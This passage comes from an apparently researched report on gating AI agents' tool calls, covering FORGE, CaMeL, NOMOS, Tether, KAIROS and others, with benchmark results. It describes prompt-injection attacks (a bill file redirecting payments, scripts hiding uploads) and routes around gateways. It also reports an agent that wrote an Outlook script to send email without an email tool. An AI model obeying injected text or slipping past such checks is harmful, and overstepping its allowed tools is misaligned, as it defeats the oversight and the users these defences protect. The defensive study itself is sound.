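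Palumbo and colleagues guarantee that no forbidden action runs as long as FORGE intercepts every relevant action and records every relevant dependency. Extra edges in the dependency graph can only cause more blocking under rules like these, but a missing edge can allow a leak. FORGE therefore delays each verdict until the graph includes everything the action depends on. This can still fail if a function starts several tasks internally and FORGE doesn't monitor them separately.

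If Dogwood's log and FORGE's graph recorded only the tool call that started `weekly_report.sh`, neither would show the upload inside the script. *Tether* (2026) tries to solve this problem by tracking files and processes inside a sandbox.

### FORGE in tests

The first test repeated the attack through a vendor's document five times, with GPT-4.1-mini as the agent. Despite a prompt that forbade leaks, the agent sent out top-secret merger plans every time. FORGE stopped every attack in each of three configurations, and the agent still completed a harmless summary task. Since the policies targeted exactly this kind of leak, the result mainly shows that the mechanism works. The average time per scenario rose from 5.3 seconds to between 7.6 and 11.1 seconds.

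In a more demanding test on τ²-Bench, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview each attempted 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks four times, with and without FORGE. The written company policy stayed in the prompt in both cases, and FORGE also enforced a Datalog translation of it. One rule blocks a booking with checked bags unless the customer asked for bags, which the booking request alone can't show.

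With FORGE, the average success rate rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks. The whole airline gain came from the 33 of 150 combinations of model and task in which FORGE blocked at least one action, where success rose by 31.1 percentage points. When FORGE blocked an action, the agent received an explanation and could correct its mistake. The benefit varied by model. GPT-5.2 rose from 63.0% to 77.5% on airline tasks, while Gemini fell slightly, from 82.5% to 81.0%.

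These gains are good evidence for enforcing a company policy outside the model, but weaker evidence for using history, because FORGE was compared with no enforcement. A stateless rule might have caught some of the blocked actions that had wrong refund arguments or incomplete lists of items.

A third test used MALADE, a system of five agents that assesses whether a drug is linked to a health outcome. An agent was supposed to have a supervisor's approval for its current session before requesting drug-label data from the US Food and Drug Administration, and approval from an earlier session didn't count. The agents made 40 unauthorized requests in 15 runs without FORGE and none with it. The system reached the correct answer in all 15 runs either way. FORGE increased the average run time from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds, partly because a blocked agent had to get approval and try again. A rule that checked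 only the data request could not have told a current approval from an old one.

### When too much is tainted

If reading one untrusted page taints everything an agent does afterwards, the agent may be safe but not very useful, because most office work involves reading text that somebody else wrote and acting on it.

Palumbo and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, in five rounds of 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacks each. They compared two policies inside FORGE. The first, from the FIDES system (Costa and colleagues, 2025), forbids any consequential call once the agent's context contains untrusted content, and forbids sending confidential information to people who aren't allowed to see it. The second, a provenance policy, checks each action separately, testing whether the user requested its effect and whether its target, such as a payee or an email address, came from an acceptable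 source. An agent can therefore act after reading an untrusted page if the page didn't supply the target.

In all the runs below, the agent also received the user's original request again after each batch of tool results, as a simple defence against being diverted from it.

| Additional defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
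| A model selects the permitted tools from the user's request | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| FORGE with the FIDES policy | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |
| FORGE with the provenance policy | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |

The objection is clearly right about the FIDES policy as FORGE applies it. Two thirds of ordinary tasks failed under that policy, while the provenance policy stopped nearly as many attacks and let almost twice as many tasks succeed. But the test puts FIDES itself at a disadvantage, because FORGE adopted the policy without the original system's ability to hide tool results from the model until it needs them. Hiding them keeps the context free of untrusted text for longer.

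Compared with selecting the tools in advance, the provenance policy cut successful attacks from 3.1% to 0.9%, but the agent also completed about 11 percentage points fewer ordinary tasks. On AgentDojo with the same model, Progent let about as few attacks succeed, with almost no loss of ordinary tasks. The two studies used different attacks and hand-written rules, so their results aren't directly comparable, but they do mean that proponents of provenance tracking need to show what it adds.

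GPT-4o is also an old model. If newer models resist most injections on their own, as Anthropic's test of its latest models suggests, a policy that blocks the same amount of useful work prevents fewer attacks. A company might still accept that loss for an agent with access to merger plans, because the policy doesn't depend on the model's resistance, but the loss wouldn't be worth it for an agent that answers questions about deliveries.

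### CaMeL: a plan made in advance

Over-tainting is worst when a system labels the whole conversation, so one remedy is to label individual values. CaMeL, introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025), does this and also changes how the agent plans.

Suppose a shop employee asks for a refund on the order that a customer named in their latest message. A first model reads only the employee's request and writes the whole plan as a short program, roughly like this:

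```python
message = read_latest_message("C-318")
order   = extract(message, "order number")
details = look_up_order(order)
issue_refund(order, details.account, details.price)
```

The `extract` step calls a second model, which reads the customer's message but has no tools. A separate interpreter runs the program. It tags each value with its source and permitted recipients, and checks the shop's rules before every tool call.

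An instruction hidden in the message can't add a step, because the first model never reads the message, but it can still make the second model return a different order number. The interpreter's record shows that the number came from the customer, so a rule can require further evidence, such as a match between the order and account C-318. If the same program also emails the staff schedule, the customer's message doesn't taint that email, because none of the email's contents came from the message. If one model had read the message and then written the email, FORGE would have to treat the email as tainted, because its contents might have come from the message.

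CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without a defence. FORGE's policies caused a much larger loss, but the studies used different models, so the figures don't allow a direct ranking. CaMeL has most trouble with tasks whose steps depend on untrusted text, such as the emailed to-do list in Progent's example. It also requires developers to replace the ordinary agent loop, while FORGE can be added around an existing agent.

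### Agenra: changing a limit safely

A policy is also harder to edit when its permissions get used up. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) gives the example of a task that may delete files A and B once each. The policy lists the permission for B before the one for A, and the system uses the first permission that fits. Suppose the first permission is then widened to cover either file. If the agent deletes A first, it uses up the widened permission, and the remaining one doesn't cover B. The task fails even though the edit only added rights. The edit also lets the agent delete A twice.

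Agenra checks calls with a core written in Lean, the language that AWS used for its proofs about Cedar. Its main proofs show that if Agenra certifies a new version of the limits, every sequence of calls that the old version allowed will still work. The proofs cover the matching code that checks real calls. They assume that calls arrive one at a time and that outside services return the same results under both versions. They also rely on unverified Python code to translate the policy and pass calls to the core. On 51 edits that Shivakumar and colleagues wrote for the test, Agenra certified all 21 that preserved the old workflows and none of the 30 that didn't. But a certified edit can still be unsafe. For example, raising the limit on sending a report from one to two breaks no workflow but permits a second send that the user may not have wanted. Like a sum of requests, Agenra counts a call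 against its limit before the tool runs, so money or messages already on their way are included even if the tool is slow.

### Evidence that would settle the matter

There is a strong case for checking refunds against earlier calls, because the amounts are exact and the rule is short. Where to keep the total is still an open question, but the payment service's ledger is the better choice if the shop can change that service. For the email, a stateless rule can't distinguish the leak from the harmless message, but FORGE's results show how much ordinary work a provenance rule may block.

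A direct experiment would give the same agents the same tasks under three versions of one policy. The first would use only the current call, the second an ordered log of the session and the third an event graph. The differences in successful attacks and completed tasks would measure what the log and the graph each add. Some tasks should involve several agents working in parallel, since a log and a graph can lead to different decisions there. Others should run for hours, because one untrusted page early in a session could taint hundreds of later calls. The experiment should use current models and attackers who have read the policy, and it should include a version of Progent or CaMeL written with the same care.

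Companies could learn more by reviewing their own records. For each harmful call, a reviewer could check whether the arguments alone would have revealed the harm, whether a count or sum would have, or whether the reviewer needed to know the call's sources. For each call that a provenance rule blocked, the reviewer could check whether an employee later carried out the same action by hand. If employees usually did, the rule would be delaying work more often than it prevented leaks.

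## Can the right rules be written?

Even with a complete record of past calls, a gate enforces a mistaken rule as strictly as a sound one. Most organisations keep their rules as prose in manuals for human staff, and somebody has to translate them into code. LoanLogics, which sells software for auditing mortgages, wants its agents to follow thousands of policies that lenders receive from government agencies, investors and banks, according to Pogorelec. Few companies would write that many Cedar rules by hand.

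Supporters of automatic translation think language models can do most of this work if other software checks the output. Sceptics reply that checks such as Cedar Analysis can't show whether the organisation wants the rule. Automatic translation also can't recover policies that were never written down. Frank Dickson, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), says some company policies exist only in the memories of long-serving employees or as unrecorded exceptions.

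### By hand, from a document or for each task

An engineer who writes rules by hand can ask a manager what a sentence in the document means. Writing rules by hand is probably the best method for a few limits like the shop's, and AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* also describes it as a reasonable way to start. It becomes slow when the document has hundreds of clauses and changes often.

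A policy compiler uses a language model to turn a company's whole policy document into rules once, before the agent starts work. The company can review those rules, and they stay the same for every customer. Progent can instead generate rules for each task from the user's request. These rules can be narrower, but nobody can review them in advance, and they can't contain facts that the request leaves out.

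### NOMOS: from a sentence to a rule

NOMOS, the compiler that Yu and colleagues presented in October 2026, works in four passes:

1. PARSE splits the policy document into clauses.
2. EXTRACT gives the clauses to a language model, which proposes candidate rules.
3. RESOLVE compares each candidate with the list of tools and repairs or rejects it if it couldn't work.
4. MATERIALIZE writes out the surviving rules, each with the sentence it came from, and a report of every repair and rejection.

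Only EXTRACT uses a language model. Because the model's output can vary each time, NOMOS runs this pass five times and keeps a rule only if it appears in most runs.

The model doesn't write code. It chooses a condition from a fixed list and names the tools to which the condition applies. A person prepares the list beforehand, along with a program that evaluates each condition, the arguments it reads and the tools that can change its result. From the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified", NOMOS produces roughly this rule:

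```
block  update_reservation_flights
while  cabin_is_basic_economy
```

Other rules block a tool until a condition holds, for example until the customer has confirmed a booking. If the necessary fact is missing, an "until" rule blocks the call, but a "while" rule lets it through, as a Cedar forbid does when it fails to evaluate. NOMOS therefore prefers "until" rules for confirmations and authorisations. It takes facts only from tool results and the user's messages, so an agent can't satisfy a rule by claiming that the user has approved something.

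### A rule that blocks its own prerequisite

In the retail part of τ²-Bench, the company policy tells the agent to begin by authenticating the customer, either by email address or by name and ZIP code. EXTRACT turned this into a rule that no conversation could satisfy:

```
candidate:  block every tool while the user is not authenticated
problem:    only find_user_id_by_email and find_user_id_by_name_zip
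            can authenticate a user, and the rule blocks both
repair:     remove those two tools from the rule
```

RESOLVE finds this deadlock without interpreting the sentence. If *T* is the set of tools that a rule blocks and *E* is the set of tools that can lift the block, RESOLVE replaces *T* with *T* − *E*.

Other candidates failed in different ways. A confirmation rule covered eight read-only tools, so the agent would have needed the customer's approval to check a flight's status. Some rules depended on an argument that the tool didn't have. Several airline rules required authentication, although the airline has no tool for it, and would have blocked their tools permanently. The counts were as follows:

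| | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate rules from five runs | 79 | 53 |
| Repaired and kept in the process | 5 | 5 |
| Rejected as unworkable or too broad | 24 | 2 |
| Rejected because too few runs proposed them | 3 | 1 |
| Merged with an identical rule | 42 | 45 |
| Rules finally enforced | 10 | 5 |

Most of the drop from 79 candidates to 10 rules is harmless, because the five runs often propose the same rule. Structural defects matter more. They led to the repair or rejection of 29 of the 79 airline candidates (37%) and 7 of the 53 retail candidates (13%).

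Yu and colleagues also switched off all the checks for a separate set of candidate rules. As a result, 8 of the airline's 14 rules and 3 of the retailer's 5 could not function. A larger commercial model made similar mistakes. Six of its 91 airline candidates read an argument that the tool lacked, and one of its finished rules would have refused every call. There is therefore a strong case for checking the rules even if the translator improves. But RESOLVE looks for deadlocks one rule at a time, so it can miss two rules that each block the tool the other needs.

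### Replaying rules over old conversations

A rule can also run as written but enforce the opposite of the policy. A telecom policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. NOMOS produced a rule that blocked payment requests when a bill was overdue, the only time an agent should send one.

To find such mistakes, NOMOS replays its rules over recorded conversations in which the agent worked without them. It counts the calls that each rule would have refused in conversations that ended successfully, and flags a rule if it would have refused at least 90% of a tool's calls. The telecom rule's condition would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests, but none of 44 calls to a tool that resumes service on a phone line. The right repair was therefore to remove payment requests from the rule and keep the rest.

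AWS's log-only mode provides similar evidence from new traffic, and AWS's *StartPolicyGeneration* recommends it for generated policies before they go into production. A replay is quicker because the conversations already exist, but it is less realistic in that a live agent would change its plan after a refusal, while the recording continues as before.

The replay flagged none of the airline rules, although at least one was wrong. The airline lets basic-economy passengers change cabin if they keep the same flights, but the rule shown above also refused those changes. Yu and colleagues found the mistake only when they examined individual refusals that another language model had disputed. Their hand-written rules contained the same mistake, so comparing the two sets could not have revealed it.

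### Results on τ²-Bench

The researchers measured violations by checking the agent's state-changing calls, such as cancellations and refunds, against hand-written rules separate from the compiled ones. The agent ran on Gemma 4 26B, a small open-weight model that had also extracted the compiled rules. It attempted 50 airline tasks five times each and 114 retail tasks four times each.

| | Airline, no gate | Airline, NOMOS | Retail, no gate | Retail, NOMOS |
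|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-changing calls | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
| Calls that broke the policy | 234 (66.3%) | 3 (2.6%) | 188 (30.8%) | 40 (6.9%) |
| Violation rate under a looser reading | 36.8% | 2.6% | 13.6% | 5.3% |
| Attempts that completed the task | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |

The two readings differ on one clause, which requires the agent to list the details of a database change and get an explicit "yes" before making it. If a customer gives one "yes" to two changes that the agent has just described, the second change is a violation on the strict reading but not on the looser one. NOMOS reduces violations by a factor of 26 for the airline and 4.5 for the retailer on the strict reading, and still reduces them by factors of 14 and 2.6 on the looser one.

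A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged 159 calls using the same clauses as the hand-written checker. The calls came from a sample that deliberately included many violations. Claude and the checker disagreed on 77 calls, and more than half of those disagreements (43) were about what the confirmation clause required. In another 30, Claude had the facts wrong, and in 3 the checker had missed a violation. The airline or retailer has to decide what it meant by the confirmation clause, because better translation can't settle that.

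The gain in completed airline tasks was statistically significant for completing the same task two, three or four times in a row, but not for single attempts. The small fall for retail was not significant either. Some of the airline gain may come from tasks in which the agent should do nothing. When Yu and colleagues repeated the airline test with Llama 3.3 70B, the agent with NOMOS succeeded in 117 of 250 conversations but made only 28 state-changing calls across all 250, so at least 89 of the successes involved no changes. A strict gate has an advantage on such tasks that it wouldn't have at a shop where most customers are owed a refund.

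Of the 40 remaining retail violations, 21 broke two clauses that NOMOS had never turned into rules. One restricts which payment method can receive a refund, and the other forbids exchanging an item for itself. Such omissions are more dangerous than the authentication deadlock because they cause no error, whereas staff would notice within minutes that a deadlocked agent couldn't help anyone.

The compiled airline rules did at least as well as the hand-written ones. Agents completed 47.6% of attempts under the 10 compiled rules, 42.8% under 16 hand-written rules and 46.4% under 14 rules compiled by the larger model. Only the gap between 47.6% and 42.8% was significant. The researchers wrote the 16 rules themselves, so the result is weak evidence about how well rules written by a company's own policy experts would do.

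### "Pay the bill"

NOMOS and Progent meet directly in a test on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Yu and colleagues ran Progent's published code with Gemma as both the agent and the policy writer:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 64.9% | 79.2% |
| Progent, generated rules | 5.6% | 52.1% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS | 0.0% | 67.4% | 70.8% |

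One task explains much of the difference. The user asks the agent to pay the bill in `bill-december-2023.txt`. In the attacked version, the file tells the agent to send money to an attacker's account. In simplified form, the two systems apply these rules:

```
Progent, from the request:
    allow send_money
    (the request gives no account number to put in a condition)

NOMOS, from the policy document:
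    block send_money
    while the user hasn't named the recipient
          and the recipient isn't in the transaction history
```

When a user asks an agent to pay a bill without identifying the payee's account, a rule based only on the request can't distinguish the company that sent the bill from an attacker. Twelve of the 16 successful attacks on Progent came from this task and a similar one, in which the user asks the agent to pay a bill "like last month".

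NOMOS blocks payment to the attacker's account because the account number is in neither the request nor the transaction history. But the real payee's account number also appears only in the bill, so NOMOS blocks the legitimate payment too. A real customer could check the account number and type it into the conversation, but AgentDojo's user gives one instruction and never replies.

This rule interferes with some kinds of work more than others. On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, a rule of the same kind reduced the success rate of attacks from 70.5% to zero, but it also reduced the completion rate of ordinary tasks from 90.5% to 14.3%. Many of those tasks require the agent to follow a link or write to a channel that it found in a message, which is also what an attacker would want it to do. On travel tasks, the completion rate fell only from 75.0% to 70.0%.

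The zero in the table also leaves out some harm. In 8 of 288 attacks, the agent sent an unwanted payment to someone already in the transaction history. The benchmark didn't count these as successes because the money didn't reach the attacker. Under Llama, the agent once made four such payments of $10,000 when the user had only asked a question. Five $400 refunds to a known customer would also pass this rule. An attacker might also become a known payee by first sending the user a small payment, a method that AgentDojo's attacks can't test.

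The comparison favours NOMOS in some respects. AgentDojo has no written banking policy, so Yu and colleagues wrote one and revised it after watching the agent do ordinary tasks. Progent had no such document, although an operator could give it a hand-written list of permitted payees. The comparison used only 16 banking tasks, and the two systems did not differ significantly on ordinary tasks. Gemma is much smaller than the models companies usually trust with payments. Yu and colleagues published their rules and checker but not NOMOS itself, so outsiders can't rerun the compiler. The result is still good evidence that some rules have to come from the organisation's policy because the user's request doesn't contain them.

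### AWS's translation into Cedar and Dogwood

AWS's gateway includes a translator that turns English sentences into Cedar. AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* gives an example sentence that allows the user `refund-agent` to process refunds of less than $500. The translator turns it into a permit with the condition `context.input.amount < 500`. AWS advises policy writers to state who may do what and under which conditions, and to avoid words such as "reasonable" and ambiguous combinations such as "A or B and C". A sentence that meets these standards is already close to a rule, so the translator mainly saves people from learning Cedar's syntax.

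The output goes through the same two checks as hand-written rules. Cedar validates it against the tool schema, and AWS then runs Cedar Analysis on it. Errors from these checks guide a corrected translation. AWS says this loop significantly improves accuracy but gives no figure.

The newer translator for Dogwood accepts a whole document. It splits the text into single rules, sets aside those that Dogwood can't express, translates the others and validates the results. If validation fails, the model tries again with the error messages, up to a fixed number of times. The translator then gives the author the finished rules beside their original sentences, and a list of the sentences it set aside.

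That list addresses silent omissions, though a rule could still be lost if the model overlooked it when splitting the document. AWS gives examples of sentences that belong on the list. An instruction to act in the customer's best financial interest doesn't identify any call to allow or refuse. A rule that caps a customer's transfers across several sessions is precise, but AWS's gateway evaluates each session separately.

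Some plain-language rules can be expressed in code but leave out necessary details. "No more than three transfers per hour" could mean three by one caller or three from one account. AWS's example of a $50,000 cap on transfers doesn't specify whether failed attempts count. The translator chose to count them, and the policy's owner may not realise this choice was made.

A translation can also be right alone and wrong in company. One of AWS's examples forbids transfers unless the caller has verified their identity in the previous 15 minutes. The translator produces a permit:

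```
document:     no transfer unless verified in the last 15 minutes
translation:  permit transfer when verified in the last 15 minutes
alternative:  forbid transfer unless verified in the last 15 minutes
```

This works if it is the only permit for transfers. But suppose another sentence allows managers to make transfers, and the translator turns that into a permit too. A manager could then make a transfer without verification, because one matching permit is enough. The forbid would still block that transfer. Both versions are well formed and use real tool names, so validation would accept either.

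### VeriGuard: proof against a contract

Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, propose a stronger check. A language model writes a rule as a Python function and also writes a contract, a formal statement of what the function must do. For the shop's limit, the contract could be:

```
{ amount is a number }  refund_policy  { if it allows the refund, amount ≤ 500 }
```

The left part of the contract must be true before the function runs, and the right part must be true afterwards. VeriGuard first looks for ambiguities in the request and asks the user to resolve them, or picks a plausible interpretation if nobody is available. It then tests the function on generated examples. Finally, a program called Nagini tries to prove that the function meets the contract for every input. If the proof fails, the model receives the error and revises its work.

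If the model writes 5,000 in the function and 500 in the contract, the proof fails and exposes the mistake, but the proof succeeds if the model mistakenly writes 5,000 in both. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on a person checking that the contract matches what the user intended.

The guarantee can also fail while the agent is running, because a language model reads the agent's input and output and fills in the function's arguments. If the model misreads $700 as $70, even a verified function will allow the refund. An attacker could cause such an error by planting text that the model reads. The shop could avoid this by taking the amount directly from the tool call, but a rule about the meaning of an email might still need a model.

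On Agent Security Bench, VeriGuard reduced attack success to zero with all four models tested. So did a simpler defence in which a language model checked whether each action complied with the policy. Task completion rates were 12 to 23 percentage points higher with VeriGuard than with that defence, but the proofs may not explain the difference. When the researchers added VeriGuard's components one at a time, attack success fell to zero before they added the proof. These results therefore don't show that proofs stop any attack that generated and tested code would miss.

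How VeriGuard handled refusals mattered much more. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, agents completed 44.6% of tasks when VeriGuard blocked forbidden tool calls without explanation, and 63.3% when it also identified the broken policy and requested a new plan. Explaining the violation without blocking the call was unsafe, because 11.9% of attacks succeeded. These results support returning a reason with each refusal, as Progent and Microsoft's toolkit do.

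### What the policy's owner has to check

Suppose the shop gives its refund manual to one of these systems. Different mistakes would need different checks:

| Mistake in the shop's rules | What could find it |
|---|---|
| A rule names a tool that the shop doesn't have | Schema validation or NOMOS's static checks |
| A rule requires a customer to be both Gold and Platinum | Cedar Analysis |
| A rule blocks order lookups until the agent has looked up the order | NOMOS's static checks or a replay |
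| The refund limit is $5 instead of $500 | A replay, because the rule would refuse most ordinary refunds |
| The refund limit is $5,000 instead of $500 | VeriGuard's proof if the contract has the right figure, or a test refund of $700 |
| The translator left out the $1,000 limit per session | A person who compares the manual with the rules, clause by clause |

Ordinary traffic is much better at exposing rules that are too strict than rules that are too loose. The owner therefore needs test calls that the rules should refuse, and should take them from the manual, not from the translated rules. For the shop, these would include the $700 refund and the five $400 refunds.

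The owner also has to decide points that the manual doesn't cover, such as whether a rejected payment counts towards the session limit. A manual may also contain instructions that no gate can enforce. Shashi Bellamkonda, another analyst quoted by CBINEWS, points out that a finance department can set a limit on refunds, but an instruction to use good judgement with upset customers needs a person to interpret it.

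This work continues after deployment. AWS's Greenlight can draft rules from a company's procedures and logs of tool calls, and later propose changes based on recent activity. Logs are useful evidence of how agents behave, but a poor basis for deciding what to permit. In the airline test, two thirds of the unguarded agent's state-changing calls broke the policy, and rules based on that record could have permitted many of those violations. Greenlight requires a team to approve each change, but if proposals arrive constantly, reviewers may come to approve them as readily as users approve Claude Code's permission prompts.

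## Does every action reach the checkpoint?

Even a complete and correct set of rules protects the shop only if the agent has no way to pay a refund or send out a file except through the gateway, and if it is clear from each call what will happen when it runs. Brooker's box depends on both conditions, and the call that runs `weekly_report.sh` doesn't meet the second.

Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) point out in *KAIROS* that a check on tool calls covers only declared tools. Whether it covers every action depends on how the operator has set up the machine, which the check can't control.

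### Routes around the gateway

At a conference in Toronto, Michael Forrester of the consulting firm Accenture described an employee who wanted an agent to send an email. The company hadn't given the agent an email tool, so the agent wrote a script that sent the message through Outlook with the employee's own access. The blogger bengreenberg retells the story in *Your Agent Has a Side Door* and adds that it involved no security violation, because the approved machine already had everything the agent used. The anecdote is second-hand, but nothing in it is unusual, since an agent with an unrestricted shell on an office computer can do most of what the person at the keyboard can do.

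The post recommends starting from the action instead of the tool list, then writing down every route to it and whose identity the service would receive. For refunds at the shop, the list might look like this:

| Route to a refund | Identity the payment service receives | Does the gateway check it? |
|---|---|---|
| The `issue_refund` tool | The gateway's | Yes |
| A script that uses a payment key saved on the machine | The shop's | No |
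| A browser already signed in to the payment provider's website | The employee's | No |

Refunds paid by script or browser also never enter the gateway's running total. If the agent pays two $400 refunds through the gateway and three more through the browser, the customer receives $2,000, but the gateway's total is only $800, which is within the session limit.

Some tools don't use the network, so a gateway can't intercept their calls. For example, an agent could delete the shop's order archive with a local file tool. A hook in the harness could check that call, or a sandbox could make the archive read-only.

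Traffic that passes through the gateway may still go unchecked by its rules. AWS's gateway, for example, doesn't apply its Cedar rules to requests for MCP resources, and these requests can also carry data out. Some servers let the client fill in part of a resource address, and the client could put a piece of a customer's record there. Since July, the `Mcp-Method` header has identified the kind of each request, so a gateway can refuse any kind the shop has no rule for.

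### Running a command before deciding

If a shell command's text doesn't reveal its effect, running it to find out isn't safe, because a customer file may be gone by then.

*Tether*, which researchers at Google DeepMind, Google and two American universities published in November 2026, describes a way to run the command before its effects become real:

1. The command runs in a disposable layer on top of the real files. It can read them, but its changes go into a temporary directory.
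2. A tracer records the command's system calls, and a local proxy holds each outgoing network request.
3. An inference program translates this record into abstract actions. There are 11 kinds, including read, copy, delete and upload.
4. A monitor checks each action against the policy and updates the sensitivity labels on files.
5. If the policy permits every action, Tether commits the changes to the real files. Otherwise, it discards them.

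The proxy can't hold every request until the command finishes, because a program may need a response to continue. So Tether checks everything the command has done so far, then forwards or drops the request. If a later line in the script breaks a rule, Tether can discard the file changes but can't recall a request that the proxy has already forwarded.

Each file has a confidentiality label, which is Public, Internal, Sensitive or Secret in ascending order. A separate label records whether its contents come from a trusted source. The agent has labels too, which reflect what it has read. In simplified form, the rules for confidentiality are:

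```
copy(a, b):       label(b)     := label(a)
read(a):          label(agent) := the higher of label(agent) and label(a)
write(b):         label(b)     := the higher of label(b) and label(agent)

upload(a, host):  allow if label(a) and label(agent) are both Public,
                  otherwise deny
```

In the paper's example, the agent may send status reports to GitHub, a site for sharing code, but must not send it the company's inventory of servers. The inventory starts as Sensitive and the report as Public. The agent proposes three commands:

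```
1.  curl --json @scratch/report.txt https://api.github.com
2.  cp data/servers.csv scratch/report.txt
3.  curl --json @scratch/report.txt https://api.github.com
```

| Command | Inferred action | Label of `report.txt` afterwards | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Upload `report.txt` | Public | Allow |
| 2 | Copy `servers.csv` to `report.txt` | Sensitive | Allow |
| 3 | Upload `report.txt` | Sensitive | Deny |

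The two uploads use exactly the same command, so no stateless rule could allow one and block the other. A sandbox with a list of approved hosts would allow both, or block both if GitHub weren't on the list.

If the agent copies the inventory to a temporary file and then copies that file to the report, the label follows the data and the same upload rule still works. Dogwood searches a log of events instead of labelling files, so it needs a separate pattern for each possible chain of copies, or a broad rule that also blocks harmless uploads. With three ways to copy a file, covering chains of up to four copies would take 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 patterns.

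System calls don't show how a program used what it read, so if a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second file as if it contains data from the first. This helps with the shop's third test action. If `weekly_report.sh` reads the customer file and then contacts an outside address, Tether treats the request as an upload of that file and drops it, even if the script encrypted the data first and no matter who added the upload to the script. But Tether wouldn't stop the $700 refund, because none of its 11 actions includes an amount of money.

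Copying a file with `cp` doesn't change the agent's own label, because the file's contents never enter the conversation. This avoids some of the over-tainting that FORGE causes. But if the agent prints the inventory on the screen, its label rises to Sensitive, and under the rules above it can't upload even a public file afterwards. The language has no action that lowers a label, although the researchers say they could easily add one.

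### Tether's results

The researchers replayed recorded sessions from two benchmarks for coding agents. MonitoringBenchHonest covers system administration, and LinuxArena covers work on software services in simulated production environments. In the adversarial sessions, the agent also pursued a harmful side task. For comparison, the researchers ran the classifier from Claude Code's auto mode on the same sessions, once with its default rules and once with Tether's policy added to its instructions.

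| | MonitoringBenchHonest | LinuxArena |
|---|---|---|
| **Adversarial sessions blocked** | | |
| Tether | 199 of 199 | 145 of 145 |
| Auto mode, default rules | 173 of 199 | 142 of 145 |
| Auto mode with Tether's policy | 164 of 199 | 143 of 145 |
| **Benign sessions wrongly blocked** | | |
| Tether | 5 of 218 (2.3%) | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |
| Auto mode, default rules | 77 of 218 (35.3%) | 78 of 1,372 (5.7%) |
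| Auto mode with Tether's policy | 32 of 218 (14.7%) | 23 of 1,372 (1.7%) |

Tether has a clear advantage on MonitoringBenchHonest. On LinuxArena, the classifier with Tether's policy missed only two attacks and wrongly blocked a third as many benign sessions. But neither configuration of the classifier detected attacks hidden inside scripts, which Tether was built to catch.

Most of Tether's 74 false positives are defensible. In 50 of them, the agent edited a protected system file without being asked to, and in 7 it contacted a host that wasn't declared for the task. The other 17 came from reading secret files, for instance when a command searched the whole disk. Tether can't determine whether the agent used any of the secret text, so it blocks what follows.

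The researchers refined their policy on benchmark sessions until it no longer blocked too much benign work. A policy for a new workplace would probably cause more false alarms at first. Even with a false-alarm rate of 5%, Tether would block about 50 benign sessions for every attack it stopped if one session in 1,000 were adversarial.

The policy has 24 rules, and the researchers proved seven properties of it in Lean. One is that an agent that starts without Secret data can never read any, however many commands it runs. The proofs assume that Tether correctly infers actions from system calls, but the inference code has no such proof. To find faults in that code, the researchers had a language model attack Tether. The attacks succeeded 40% of the time against an early version and never against the repaired third version. This is good evidence that the repairs worked, but weaker evidence that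 no other faults remain.

### What "in scope" excludes

The perfect score covers only sessions in which every action ran in the foreground and had effects that Tether can model. The researchers left out sessions that had background processes or database queries, and sessions they couldn't replay. They also excluded attacks that break no rule about files, hosts or privileges, such as planting a flaw in code that the agent is allowed to edit.

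The paper estimates that 28.2% of MonitoringBenchHonest sessions and 22.1% of LinuxArena sessions require a judgement about content that no formal monitor can make. In a further 36.3% and 71.5% respectively, Tether can detect when the agent starts a background process or uses a database, and can block it, but can't follow the data any further. The paper doesn't make clear what total these percentages refer to, so they don't give the share of all attacks that Tether would stop.

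Blocking every database query would close that gap, but it would also interrupt legitimate work, which the 5% figure doesn't include. If the shop's weekly report draws on a database of orders, Tether would have to block the report or refer it to a person every week. The prototype also slows commands considerably, and it can decrypt web traffic only for the simulated services in its tests.

### KAIROS: holding an action until its effects are clear

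Like Tether, KAIROS checks operations instead of tool calls, but it can also postpone a decision. It runs an unmodified agent in a lightweight virtual machine and intercepts the file changes and network requests that leave the machine.

Suppose Alice asks an agent to set up a software project, and the web guide it follows includes a step to install a script that runs whenever someone records a change to the code. Legitimate projects often use such scripts, so blocking all of them would block useful work. KAIROS puts the script in a copy of the files that only the agent can use, and lets the agent continue. When the agent records a change, the script runs and tries to send out Alice's private key. The policy blocks that request. A judge model then reviews the evidence and discards the script too.

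KAIROS can postpone a network request only if the agent doesn't need the real answer. It gives the agent a stand-in answer, for example that the request succeeded. At the shop, the agent might then wrongly tell a customer that a refund had gone through while KAIROS was still holding the request.

On AgentDojo, KAIROS reduced attack success from 47.0% to 2.7%. The agent completed 85.1% of ordinary tasks with KAIROS and 82.7% without it. A strict version that refused everything the policy couldn't approve stopped about as many attacks, but the agent completed only 42.7% of ordinary tasks. KAIROS, which postpones decisions and consults a judge, preserved much more useful work than FORGE's policies did on the same benchmark, although the studies used different set-ups.

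Hempel and colleagues guarantee that nothing leaves the virtual machine unchecked, whatever the agent does, but they treat the connection to the model's provider as internal and assume that the provider doesn't cooperate with the attacker. That assumption may not be enough, because the attack on Claude Cowork sent files to an attacker's account at the model's provider without the provider's cooperation. An operator would also need to restrict that connection to the operator's own account.

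### When agents worked around restrictions

These gaps would matter less if agents always used the routes their designers intended. Incidents in 2026 show that they sometimes don't.

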